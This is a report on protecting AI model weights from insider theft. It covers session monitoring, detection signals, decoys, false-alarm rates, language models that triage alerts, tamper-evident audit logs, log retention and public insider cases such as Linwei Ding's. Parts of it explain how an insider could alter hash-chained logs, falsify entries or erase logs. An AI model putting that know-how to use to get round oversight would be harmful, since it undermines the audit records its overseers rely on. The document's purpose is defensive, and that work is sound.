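Many cloud services don't log reads of individual files until an administrator turns that logging on. A company that forgets to do so may have no record of who read its model checkpoints, even if it has a complete record of who changed the checkpoint store's settings.

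The largest gap in monitoring is approved code. If a researcher runs an approved notebook that loads a checkpoint, the broker records that she started it, the host sensor records that it opened the file, and the store records two terabytes of reads. None of these records show what the code did with the weights in memory, so a legitimate evaluation looks the same as misuse. Training jobs have the same problem. Monitoring works much better when staff use narrow, reviewed functions such as "compare this layer", because the log then records nearly everything that happened.

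Analysts also need to connect records across systems, because a theft might appear as a sign-in on one system, a new credential on another and a large read on a third. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company modeled on Google's published infrastructure, with 200 employees, 23 services, 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack. Without the inventory that links each laptop to its owner, the detection software treated an employee and her laptop as unrelated, and false alarms rose by 64%. The simulation otherwise assumes that every system keeps complete logs, so its detection rates are best cases.

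### Signals that concern weights

Most security products look for malware and suspicious logins. Stealing weights with a valid credential may involve neither, so an AI developer needs its own signals, nearly all of which have innocent explanations.

| Signal | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Someone reads a checkpoint outside their project | Helping a colleague |
| An account reads far more than usual | A backup, or a restart after a hardware failure |
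| Someone downloads a full model from the registry | A release test |
| A new export or replication job appears | A move to another data center |
| A personal job loads the production checkpoint | Debugging |
| Someone uses an emergency account with no open incident | An engineer who has not yet filed the ticket |
| An approver accepts a request within seconds | Two people working side by side |

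Canale's simulation included several of these, and volume was hard to judge. Some attacks were bulk reads or copies that appeared in only one log, and at first no method with a workable number of false alarms caught them. Canale then added a separate baseline for each account, table and hour of the day, which found 29 of the 39 cases with no extra false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alarms about nightly backups and missed most of the unusual copying. Canale designed the hourly baselines after seeing that the earlier methods missed these attacks, so 29 of 39 is probably optimistic. Hourly baselines would work less well for checkpoints, because training jobs restart at unpredictable times. Comparing each large read with the scheduler's record of restarts should work better.

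The most useful comparison is between session logs and approvals. If every human read of a checkpoint requires a second person's approval, any read without a matching approval is either a fault or an attack. Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3, the security standard it adopted for its more capable models, similarly states that two-party control and limits on outgoing data make it easier to monitor access to weights.

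*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends listing each attack route, including insider access to model files and compromise of the registry, and deciding which records would reveal it. This is a good way to find missing logs before an incident occurs.

### Rules, past behavior and peers

A rule specifies in advance what to flag, such as any use of an emergency account without an open incident. Rules are precise when they match a policy that nobody should break, and a company can easily explain them to a flagged employee. But they miss whatever their writers did not think of. In Canale's simulation, rules caught 85% of attacks of the types that existed when the rules were tuned, and 22% of attacks of ten types added later.

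Behavioral detection learns what is normal for each account and flags departures from it. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights includes it from the third level upwards, for both people and service accounts. It should suit service accounts especially, because their work is repetitive. For example, the account a training job uses to restore its state should read one checkpoint at startup and nothing else. Canale found that counting all calls between services in five-minute windows was enough to reveal all 23 cases in which a service began calling something new.

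People are less regular. A researcher who joins a new team may read ten unfamiliar checkpoints in her first week, which is unusual for her even though it is normal for her new colleagues. Comparing users with their peers therefore removes many false alarms, but it requires accurate records of who works with whom. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) notes that analysts must keep adjusting models of user behavior as that behavior changes, and that a model trained at one company rarely transfers to another.

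At its fourth level, RAND also suggests mandatory vacations and job rotation for people with high privileges. Neither method needs software; the person who temporarily takes over the work may notice irregularities.

### Decoy files and credentials

A decoy is a file or credential that has no real use, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. An AI developer could put a fake checkpoint in its registry under the name of an unreleased model, or leave a fake key in a shared notebook and set an alert for any attempt to use it. *Koney* (2025) describes software that automates this on Kubernetes by placing false tokens and documents inside running containers and monitoring attempts to open them. Anthropic's report also lists honeypots, which are decoy systems, among its defenses.

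For secrets short enough to share in conversation, RAND proposes giving each group a slightly different version of a training recipe, with one setting altered. If a version turns up outside the company, the altered setting shows which group it came from. This helps investigators but comes too late to prevent the leak, and researchers may waste time on a recipe that is deliberately wrong.

*WiP* (2024) describes an experiment in which students played bankers who could earn a larger commission by improperly referring customers to a private lender. When fake loan requests made up 20% of the list, the researchers detected all of the improper referrals. The result is encouraging, but the students had a strong incentive to cheat, and no company could fill a fifth of its model registry with fakes.

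Decoys also produce false alarms, because backup software, secret scanners and curious employees open decoy files too. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026), which models insider decoys mathematically, shows that waiting for several suspicious acts before raising an alert can make this problem worse. Requiring more evidence lowers the chance of catching a malicious insider, so the company must add decoys or watch for longer to compensate. Either change gives innocent employees more chances to trip a decoy. In one configuration with ten decoys and three stages of evidence, the chance of flagging an innocent insider exceeded 99.99%. It is therefore better to have a few decoys that employees and software never touch in ordinary work than to have many that they might open by accident.

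### The base-rate problem

Suppose 5,000 employees each open one privileged session per working day, or 1.25 million sessions a year, and exactly one session is malicious. A detector catches 90% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. It will raise about 1,250 false alarms a year, and the share of its alarms that are real, its precision, is:

0.9 / (0.9 + 1,250) ≈ 0.07%

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's performance more than its detection rate does. In the example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 0.07% to 0.08%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold increases it to 0.7%.

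One analyst could review 1,250 alarms a year, only five per working day. The greater danger is that after hundreds of innocent sessions, the analyst will dismiss the malicious one too. The share of false alarms in real alert queues can be nearly as high. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research in which close to 99% of alerts were false, though it also cites industry reports of 40–45%.

Several methods can improve these odds. The table is based on a hypothetical organization in which 100 employees each open 50 sessions a year that expose weights. In this example, a second signal catches 80% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, while 30% of malicious sessions and one in a million innocent ones touch a decoy.

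| Arrangement | False alarms per year | Chance of catching the malicious session | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector on all sessions | 1,250 | 90% | 0.07% |
| One detector on the 5,000 sessions that expose weights | 5 | 90% | 15% |
| Two independent signals on all sessions | 12.5 | 72% | 5.4% |
| A decoy on all sessions | 1.25 | 30% | 19% |
| Two independent signals on the 5,000 sessions | 0.05 | 72% | 94% |

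Narrowing the set of monitored sessions brings the most benefit with the least downside, but only if the theft happens in one of the 5,000 sessions in that set. Monitoring would miss the theft of a stray checkpoint copy from an unmonitored server.

Combining signals works well only if innocent sessions rarely trigger both. Repairing an outage, for example, may require an engineer to work at 3 a.m., read an unfamiliar checkpoint and use an emergency account. If 30% of the sessions that falsely trigger the first signal also trigger the second, requiring both signals for an alert across all sessions produces 375 false alarms a year, and precision falls from 5.4% to 0.19%.

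One malicious session a year is also a pessimistic assumption for most companies. If there is one every ten years, the detector's precision on 5,000 sessions falls from 15% to about 2%.

Tests on richer data support combining signals. In Canale's simulation, untuned rules that checked one event at a time found 73% of attacks, with 4,640 false alarms a day. The best method gave less weight to frequent signals and passed suspicion between linked accounts, devices and jobs. It found 71% of attacks, with 19 false alarms a day. Passing suspicion along these links helped most with attacks that crossed several systems, raising their detection rate from 62% to 81% at ten false alarms a day.

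*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler method on eight sets of alerts. The method scores an alert higher if it is severe, rare, irregular in timing, or close to many other alerts or many different kinds of alert on the same machine or account. The combined score ranked a real alert above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone. Most of the data came from test networks, but the method needs no training data and very little computing power.

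### Why scores on synthetic data mislead

Companies rarely publish logs of their employees' behavior, so most research on insider detection uses the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, which simulates an organization's logins, emails, web visits and file access. According to *Anomaly Detection for Scenario-based Insider Activities using CGAN Augmented Data* (2021), the commonly used version covers 1,000 users, including 70 insiders, over 500 days. The paper's processed data contained 330,452 benign records and 966 malicious ones.

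Malicious records are therefore about 3,600 times as common as malicious sessions in the example above. With the same 90% detection rate and 0.1% false alarm rate, the detector would flag about 869 malicious records and 330 benign ones, so its precision would be 72% instead of 0.07%.

The false-alarm rate is also likely too low. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) points out that CERT's creators generated innocent behavior by random sampling, which makes it far more predictable than that of real employees. Even so, studies of insider detection often report false-alarm rates around 1%, which would mean 12,500 false alarms a year in the example. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that CERT lacks social engineering, unusual sign-ins and the gradual gathering of files before a theft, as well as the chat threads and code reviews that fill a modern company's logs.

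Canale's own results differed greatly outside a simulation. On a real login log from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had only one kind of record and no tables linking accounts to people, the same methods found the simulated attackers only once within the limit of ten false alarms a day.

### Google's test with real employees

The best evidence from a real company is about Facade, a system Google has used against insider threats since 2018. Kantchelian and colleagues, nearly all at Google, describe how it assesses whether an employee has a plausible reason to open a resource. One neural network summarizes the employee's role, team, meetings and code reviews, and another summarizes the resource by who has used it before. Training places the two summaries close together when the access is normal, and the distance between them is the suspicion score.

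Google has few real insider attacks to learn from, so it trained Facade, its insider detection system, with artificial ones made by pairing employees with other people's actions. Facade also ignores an odd event if several similar colleagues did something similar. This assumes, as two-party authorization does, that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one.

To test Facade, 15 employees spent two weeks using their own accounts to look for sensitive information outside their normal work. One group sought AI research, including source code and model weights. The testers' 980 recorded actions were mixed with the activity of a company with more than 100,000 employees.

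The paper reports a single-event false-alarm rate as low as 0.0003%, meaning analysts would have to review that share of events to reach the most suspicious attack event. Google logs about ten billion relevant events a year, so this is still about 80 events a day. Ranking people instead of events worked better. With ten investigations a day, Facade found three or four of the 15 testers.

This is an impressive result given how many employees Google has, but 11 or 12 testers went undetected. The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that analysts recognize every attacker they investigate. However, Facade is one of several detection systems at Google, and others might have caught the testers if they had copied data out.

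Facade's main limitation, which matters more for AI developers, is that it cannot detect misuse that looks like an employee's everyday work. It could flag a salesperson opening a checkpoint, but probably not a researcher misusing a checkpoint she trains every day. It also doesn't cover service accounts or AI agents. The ASL-3 standard in Anthropic's May 2025 report leaves a similar gap. It covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, and excludes those who have or can request such access.

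### Language models that triage alerts

Because analysts' attention is scarce, many companies want language models to sort alerts and close the false ones. Some tests have gone well. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly, but half of those alerts were real attacks, a far higher share than in a normal queue. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent caught 461 of 475 real incidents (97%) and rejected 73% of false alarms. Human analysts typically catch 85–90% and reject 70–80%, by the paper's estimate.

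Another test had much worse results at first. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,247 alerts and let it search the surrounding logs for evidence. With five common ways of organizing its reasoning, the model missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. It often treated a search that returned nothing as evidence that there was no attack. Asking it to review its own decision made the results worse. One such method corrected 16 errors but introduced 79.

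Tsegai and colleagues then split the work between several agents. One proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third decides between them, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This design missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from outsiders scanning websites, so the result is weak evidence of how well the design detects insiders.

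*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system tested on real alerts from a large company. The system kept rewriting a model's instructions until the model missed no threats among past alerts, then tested those instructions on later alerts. The model missed no threats in three of four alert categories and 19% in the fourth. One of the four test sets contained only five threats, and the company's analysts had decided what counted as a threat, so the model may have learned their mistakes too.

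Canale tested newer models on simulated attacks that included insiders. Google's Gemini 4 closed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. A fixed policy helped by sending the most serious alerts straight to analysts and letting the model close others only when it was very confident. With this policy and better detection in the earlier stages, the full system found 61% of attacks with about six false alarms a day. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 detected attacks that depended on its decision, but it dismissed four of 23 in a second set of simulations. The full system found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used for tuning.

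An AI developer can use a model to shorten the general alert queue, but it has little reason to let the model close alerts about weights. If monitoring of the weights is narrow, there may be only a handful of these alerts a year, and people can review them all.

### Deterrence and the costs of surveillance

Monitoring may also deter people who learn that they are being watched. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports a nonrandomized trial at a medical center where employees had looked at patient records without permission. An email warning after the first offense was 95% effective in preventing another, while employees who received no warning often did it again. Hospital employees who look up a record out of curiosity have little in common with an engineer selling a checkpoint to a foreign intelligence service. The result is more relevant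 to careless or curious staff, who RAND believes account for much of insider risk, and a warning email costs almost nothing.

False alarms also harm the employees who come under suspicion. If the 1,250 in the example are spread randomly across 5,000 employees, about 22% of the staff will be suspected at least once a year for something innocent. Watching only the sessions that expose weights reduces the number of investigations to about five a year, among 100 people who know that their access is unusual.

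At its fourth level, RAND's 2026 report recommends going much further than recording sessions. For staff with critical knowledge, it proposes a program that combines building-entry logs, travel, unusual meetings, and the content of their communications. This might catch an employee who passes on a training method in conversation, which session records would miss. It would also give a security team detailed knowledge of colleagues' private lives, and researchers who dislike that can easily find work elsewhere.

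Surveillance could also discourage people from reporting problems. An employee preparing a safety complaint may read documents outside her project, meet people she rarely meets, and contact a lawyer or regulator. Behavioral monitoring software could flag all of this. The conflict is foreseeable, though there is little direct evidence of how often monitoring silences employees at AI companies. RAND includes protected whistleblower channels at its second security level, before behavioral monitoring begins at the third, which seems the right order. A company should also keep those channels outside the monitoring system and tell staff what it records and who can see it.

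Session recordings are themselves sensitive because they can include keys that appeared on screen, unreleased results and private messages. Anyone who can open them has privileged access, so the company should log each viewing and require a second person to approve it beforehand.

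## Audit trails

An audit trail is a lasting record of who did what to which asset, when, and with whose approval. Session monitoring uses much of the same data to catch a theft in progress. Investigators use the audit trail weeks or years later to work out which checkpoint left the company, who took it, and whether anyone altered the model customers use.

### What one entry should contain

The engineer in the earlier example used a broker to compare one layer of a protected checkpoint. If her 2,000-gigabyte model has 100 layers of equal size, that layer is 20 gigabytes. A useful audit entry for her read might look like this:

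| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | March 12, 14:07:31 UTC |
| Person | Employee 4471 |
| Acting identity | The broker's service account |
| Action | Read layer 40 for comparison |
| Checkpoint | Hash beginning 9f3c |
| Approval | Request R-8812, approved by employee 2093, valid until 17:55 |
| Source device | Laptop LT-3306 |
| Volume read | 20 GB |

When a broker opens a model file on an engineer's behalf, the log entry needs to identify both the engineer and the service account the broker used. If it named only the service account, it would look the same for everyone who uses the broker. The entry also records the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents that in practice no two different files share. A file name is weaker evidence because anyone who can rename files can give the production model the name of an old experiment. The entry includes the volume of data read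 so that an investigator can compare what the engineer read with what her colleague approved.

No single system holds all this information, so the company has to assemble it from three records:

- **Sign-in, 13:48.** Employee 4471 signs in from laptop LT-3306 with a hardware key, which opens session S-519.
- **Approval, 13:55.** Session S-519 requests layer 40 of checkpoint 9f3c. Employee 2093 approves request R-8812, and the access service issues credential C-702.
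- **Storage read, 14:07.** Credential C-702 reads 20 GB of checkpoint 9f3c.

The credential number connects the read to the approval, and the session number connects the approval to the sign-in. Matching the records by time alone would be much less reliable, because clocks can differ between systems and dozens of engineers may be signed in at 14:07.

If four administrators share an account, the audit trail can't show which of them took an action, and each can blame the others. Likewise, if 40 training runs share a static key, as in the earlier example, the trail can't show which run used it.

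If read logs are missing, investigators lack the last record. The approval still shows that the engineer could read one layer until 17:55, but they can't tell whether she read it, or whether a flaw in the broker let her copy the whole file. They lack the same record when someone reads a stray copy on another server.

### Hash chains

An insider who steals a checkpoint may also administer the server that keeps the logs. Hash chaining makes later changes to a log detectable. For each new entry *e*ᵢ, the logging software computes:

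*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || *e*ᵢ)

Here *H* is a cryptographic hash function, || means joining two pieces of data end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every entry before it.

In a toy version, each entry is the number of gigabytes read. Each new hash is calculated by multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the entry, and taking the remainder after dividing by 997. The starting hash is zero. An insider then changes the third entry from 2,000 to 20 and recomputes the hashes.

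| Entry | Original volume | Original hash | Altered volume | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 40 | 133 | 40 | 133 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 141 | 20 | 155 |
| 4 | 5 | 388 | 5 | 822 |

If he had changed only the entry, its hash would no longer match. Because he recomputed the later hashes too, the altered log is consistent, and only someone who kept the original final hash of 388 can detect the change. The company must keep the latest hash where the log's administrators can't change it, such as in an account another team controls. If it copies the hash there once a minute, the insider has up to a minute to alter new entries unnoticed.

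The toy function would be useless in practice, because changing 2,000 to 6 gives the same hash of 141. With a real function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output.

The choice of who holds the latest hash should depend on whom the company might have to accuse. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, protects logs with hashes but requires customers to trust AWS, so the hashes don't help in a dispute with AWS. Relying on AWS is acceptable for most insider thefts, where the suspect works for the AI developer. If the suspects include the developer's own leaders, an outside party should hold the hash.

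*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method for machines that can't send their logs away continuously. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted remote computer. It uses the key to compute an authentication code for each entry's chain hash, then replaces the key with a hash of itself and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over after entry 1,000 finds only the key for entry 1,001. He can't reverse the hash function to recover earlier keys, so he can't forge earlier entries. He can delete them, but the trusted computer will detect the deletion the next time the two machines communicate.

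Schneier and Kelsey note that this method is unnecessary where a fast, reliable connection is always available, because the machine can send each log entry to the trusted computer at once. Most training clusters have such a connection. The method is more useful for a model that runs on a customer's premises and is often offline.

### Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a hash chain means recomputing every later hash, which is slow for a long log. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that an auditor needs only a few of them. For four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the log server hashes them in pairs and then hashes the two results together:

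*T* = *H*(*H*(*a* || *b*) || *H*(*c* || *d*))

Suppose an auditor has kept *T* and wants to check the third entry. The server sends her the entry, *d* and *H*(*a* || *b*). She hashes the entry to get *c*, combines it with *d*, combines the result with *H*(*a* || *b*), and compares the answer with *T*. If the insider has changed 2,000 to 20, she gets a different *c*, and the answer doesn't match *T*. This check takes two hashes from the server. A log of *N* entries takes about log₂ *N*, so doubling the number of entries adds only one hash.

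Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a log on this principle. For a log of 80 million events, whose hash tree has 27 levels, they report a proof of 3 KB, compared with perhaps 800 MB for a hash chain. Their prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when it did not have to compute the signatures itself. Either rate is far higher than logging people's access to weights requires.

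The tree also makes it possible to prove that today's log contains all of last week's log unchanged. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives the example of a log that grows from seven entries to 13, where six hashes are enough for the proof. A dishonest server could still show two auditors different logs. But each auditor checks every new log against the last one she saw, so the server would have to maintain both versions forever, and the auditors would discover the fraud as soon as they compared hashes.

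A company gains very little from a tamper-evident log if it never requests a proof. Crosby and Wallach stress that if the server's operator knows nobody will audit an entry, he can alter it safely.

### HardLog and the delay before entries are safe

Most systems send log entries to safe storage in batches, because sending each one separately slows the machine too much. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado note in *HARDLOG* (2022) that batches may wait for tens of seconds, but an attacker can tamper with logs within hundreds of milliseconds of starting an attack.

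HardLog, an audit logging system, attaches a small storage device to the server. The device accepts new log entries but doesn't overwrite old ones. Before any event that often precedes a takeover, such as starting a program or changing permissions, the server pauses until the device has every entry so far. Entries for routine events, such as file reads, reach the device within 15 milliseconds. The prototype's parts cost $120.

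HardLog slowed eight common programs by 6.3% on average. Linux's standard audit system slowed them by 9.5% and left the logs unprotected. Redis, a data store that performs many small reads and writes, ran 48% slower with HardLog. Loading a checkpoint takes fewer and larger reads, so the slowdown should be smaller, but the researchers did not test training jobs. Even a 15-millisecond delay in protecting logs may be too long, because a simple attack can tamper with them in about five milliseconds.

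HardLog has an advantage over hash chains on unreliable machines. If a server crashes before saving its latest hash, the chain may fail its check even though nobody tampered with the log. Training clusters crash often enough that staff could learn to ignore the false alarms.

The design is weaker against insiders. The device deletes logs when it receives a request signed with the administrator's key, so a dishonest administrator can erase them. To prevent this, an AI developer would need to require a second person's signature for deletions. Ahmad and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, so the design doesn't address someone who enters the server room and removes the device.

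### Missing events and false ones

Tamper evidence protects only the entries that the software recorded. If nobody turned on read logging, the log will contain no reads, even if its hash chain is intact. Once an attacker controls the machine, they can also make it record false entries with valid hashes. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no security measure can prevent this.

The best remedy for falsified logs is to record the same event in several systems with different administrators. The broker, the checkpoint store and the network equipment can each measure how much data an engineer's request moved. If the broker recorded 20 GB and the store recorded 2,000 GB, at least one record is wrong. An attacker who wanted to hide a theft would have to falsify all three.

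### Tying a deployed model to an approved checkpoint

Checkpoint hashes can also protect a model against tampering. A lineage record links each checkpoint to the one before it and to the code, data and settings that produced it. The record then links the release candidate to its approval and to the servers that run it.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on secret modifications to AI models, recommends that several people authorize each deployment and that someone independently verify that the deployed model matches an authorized checkpoint. The audit log should state who approved the model, what tests it went through and how it is supposed to behave. The report also recommends that companies keep checking the running model against a reference hash, since an attacker might replace the model after it loads.

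In a simple version, the approvers sign the checkpoint's hash, and each server checks a file's hash before loading it and refuses any file that does not match. This would stop the attack in which IBM's testers used write access to storage to replace a model. But companies often compress weights or split them across machines before serving them, which changes the hash. An attacker could swap the model during this conversion, so it needs its own audit entry with the hashes before and after, and a second person should be able to repeat it.

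Training is harder to verify because the weights change at every step, which leaves no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping a snapshot of each step, possibly with its data and random seeds, but concede that storage would be a bottleneck. For a two-terabyte model trained for 500,000 steps, the weights alone would take up a million terabytes. Hashing only the 50 checkpoints that the company saves anyway would produce less than 2 KB of hashes. Auditors could use those hashes to confirm that nobody has changed the checkpoints since they were hashed, but not that the recorded data produced them. To check that, auditors would have to repeat part of the run and get the same numbers, but training usually gives slightly different results each time.

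Matching hashes also can't detect a model that was already compromised when the company approved it. This is a serious limit, because Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main threat to a model's integrity. Lineage records still help with the cleanup, because a team that discovers a poisoned dataset can use them to find every model trained on it.

If a copy of the weights turns up outside the company, investigators can use its hash to identify the checkpoint in the lineage records, and the read log lists everyone who opened that checkpoint. A careful thief can prevent a hash match by changing a single weight, and investigators would then have to compare the weight values directly. For a popular checkpoint, the list of readers could also include most of a research team.

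### How often investigators lack logs

The security company Sophos (2023) found logs missing in nearly 42% of the attacks it investigated between January 2022 and mid-2023. Attackers had disabled or erased the logs in 82% of those cases, or about a third of all the attacks. Ahmad and colleagues cite a much higher figure, with signs of log tampering in 72% of investigations. The figures come from different samples, but both suggest tampering is common enough to justify protecting logs.

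Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Missing logs were the second most common weakness, behind inadequate MFA (59% of cases) and ahead of unprotected systems (29%). The most common reason was that the logs were unavailable. Cases in which the company hadn't kept its logs long enough doubled in a year, mostly because of firewalls that kept them for only seven days by default, or in some cases 24 hours.

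In 42% of cases, these gaps kept Sophos from determining how attackers had obtained the compromised credentials they used. Sophos also could not always tell whether ransomware groups had taken data, usually because firewall logs were missing. An AI developer in the same position would know that someone had used a researcher's account, but not whether they had taken the model weights.

About 84% of the organizations in the 2026 data had fewer than 1,000 employees. A leading AI developer probably keeps better logs than they do, but it also has far more systems to log, and an attacker needs only one unlogged system.

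### How long to keep them

Logs are useful only if they still exist when someone discovers the intrusion. Mandiant, Google's breach investigation company, reports in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that attackers in its 2025 cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Sophos reports a median of three days, but more than two-thirds of its cases came from customers whose systems it was already monitoring.

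Mandiant also gives the full distribution, so one can calculate how often a log would no longer reach back to the start of the intrusion. The table assumes that someone preserves the logs on the day of discovery.

| Logs kept for | Intrusions that began before the oldest entry |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 58% |
| 30 days | 38% |
| 6 months | 12% |
| 1 year | 6% |
| 5 years | 0.2% |

These figures cover all kinds of attack, including ransomware, whose perpetrators, unlike spies, announce themselves. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities, several of whom went unnoticed for more than a year. A company that kept logs for 90 days would have lost the earliest records of more than half of the intrusions in each group. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's own summary of the report, adds that attackers using a backdoor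 called BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for nearly 400 days and recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days.

Even these figures are probably too low for stolen weights. They include only intrusions that someone discovered, and in 48% of Mandiant's cases the victim first heard from an outsider or the attacker. Copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place, and a foreign intelligence service has no reason to reveal that it has a copy. The developer might learn of the theft years later, when a suspiciously similar model appears.

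Records of access to weights need little storage, even when kept for many years. At 100,000 entries a day and 1 KB each, they take up about 37 GB a year, less than 2% of the size of one checkpoint. Recording every operation on every server takes far more space. Ahmad and colleagues measured 313,000 entries per second on a machine running Redis, which at 500 bytes each would come to about 13.5 terabytes a day. A sensible policy would keep the detailed server logs for months and the records of sign-ins, approvals and checkpoint reads for at least five years.

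Long retention also means keeping years of data on employees' work. With Crosby and Wallach's tree, the server can delete old entries of an agreed kind and prove that it removed nothing else.

With complete records, investigators can start from a single suspicious read, like the mailbox access that exposed the 2023 Microsoft intrusion, and find every other checkpoint that the same credential, laptop or person accessed. They can then determine which credentials to revoke and whether the company has lost one layer or the whole model. They can also clear innocent people, which matters when many colleagues had the same access as the thief.

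## Insider cases and limits on copying weights out

An audit trail helps investigators only once somebody suspects a theft. In six public cases, employees or partners of AI companies took, leaked or damaged material, or allegedly did so. Most of them used access they legitimately had. Only one case, Linwei Ding's theft from Google, has led to a conviction. In most of the others, the main account comes from the company that says it was harmed.

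### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps its data centers run AI jobs efficiently. His job entitled him to read confidential documents about the chips, the machines and the programs that coordinate them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he periodically uploaded such documents to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023, copying more than 1,000 files in total.

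The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* summarizes trial evidence that Ding took more than 2,000 pages containing Google trade secrets. The trade secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but none were model weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another.

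Google had many of the usual controls. It required two-factor sign-in, authenticated every device, limited these documents to staff who worked on related projects, and logged transfers to outside storage. It also compared each employee's login location with the building where they had last used their badge. None of the access checks stopped Ding, because he needed the documents for his work. The system that monitored outgoing data recorded his uploads, but nobody acted on them for more than a year, partly because of how he had copied the files.

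On December 2, 2023, while in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed. He told an investigator on December 8 that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the first 1,000 files, and Google apparently did not look for them. He also kept his access. According to the trial evidence, he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, and therefore after signing the statement.

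Around December 29, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It suspended his access and locked his laptop remotely. It also searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which he had made 587 days before.

Transfer logs were the control that worked. A company that kept them for only six months would have found none of the first 1,000 files, because the last of those had been copied out almost eight months earlier. Badge records were less reliable. A colleague had helped make it look as though Ding was at his California office in early December, and Google discovered this from camera footage only after it had begun investigating. Any monitoring program that relies on building-entry logs has the same weakness.

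A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyer had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing,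 MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That should worry other AI developers more than theft by a skilled spy would, because a disorganized thief went undetected for 19 months at a company with unusually good security.

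### xAI's accusations against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers. He worked on components across the company's whole technology, according to court documents cited in PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. xAI sued him in 2025 for breach of his confidentiality agreement, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful access to computer data, and fraud. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on July 25, 2025, and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. He had just sold about $7 million of xAI stock.

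When he left, Li signed a certificate that he had returned or deleted all company data. NTD's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft* reports xAI's claim that its security team then noticed irregularities during a routine check. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claim that Li admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present. If xAI's account is right, Li had legitimate access, monitoring detected a problem only after he had taken the files, and the exit certificate didn't prevent the theft but gave xAI another ground for suing.

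A federal court granted xAI a temporary restraining order on September 2, 2025. Li's lawyer had conceded that the court would issue one, but worried that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Such an order restricts a defendant while a case continues and is not a finding that he stole anything.

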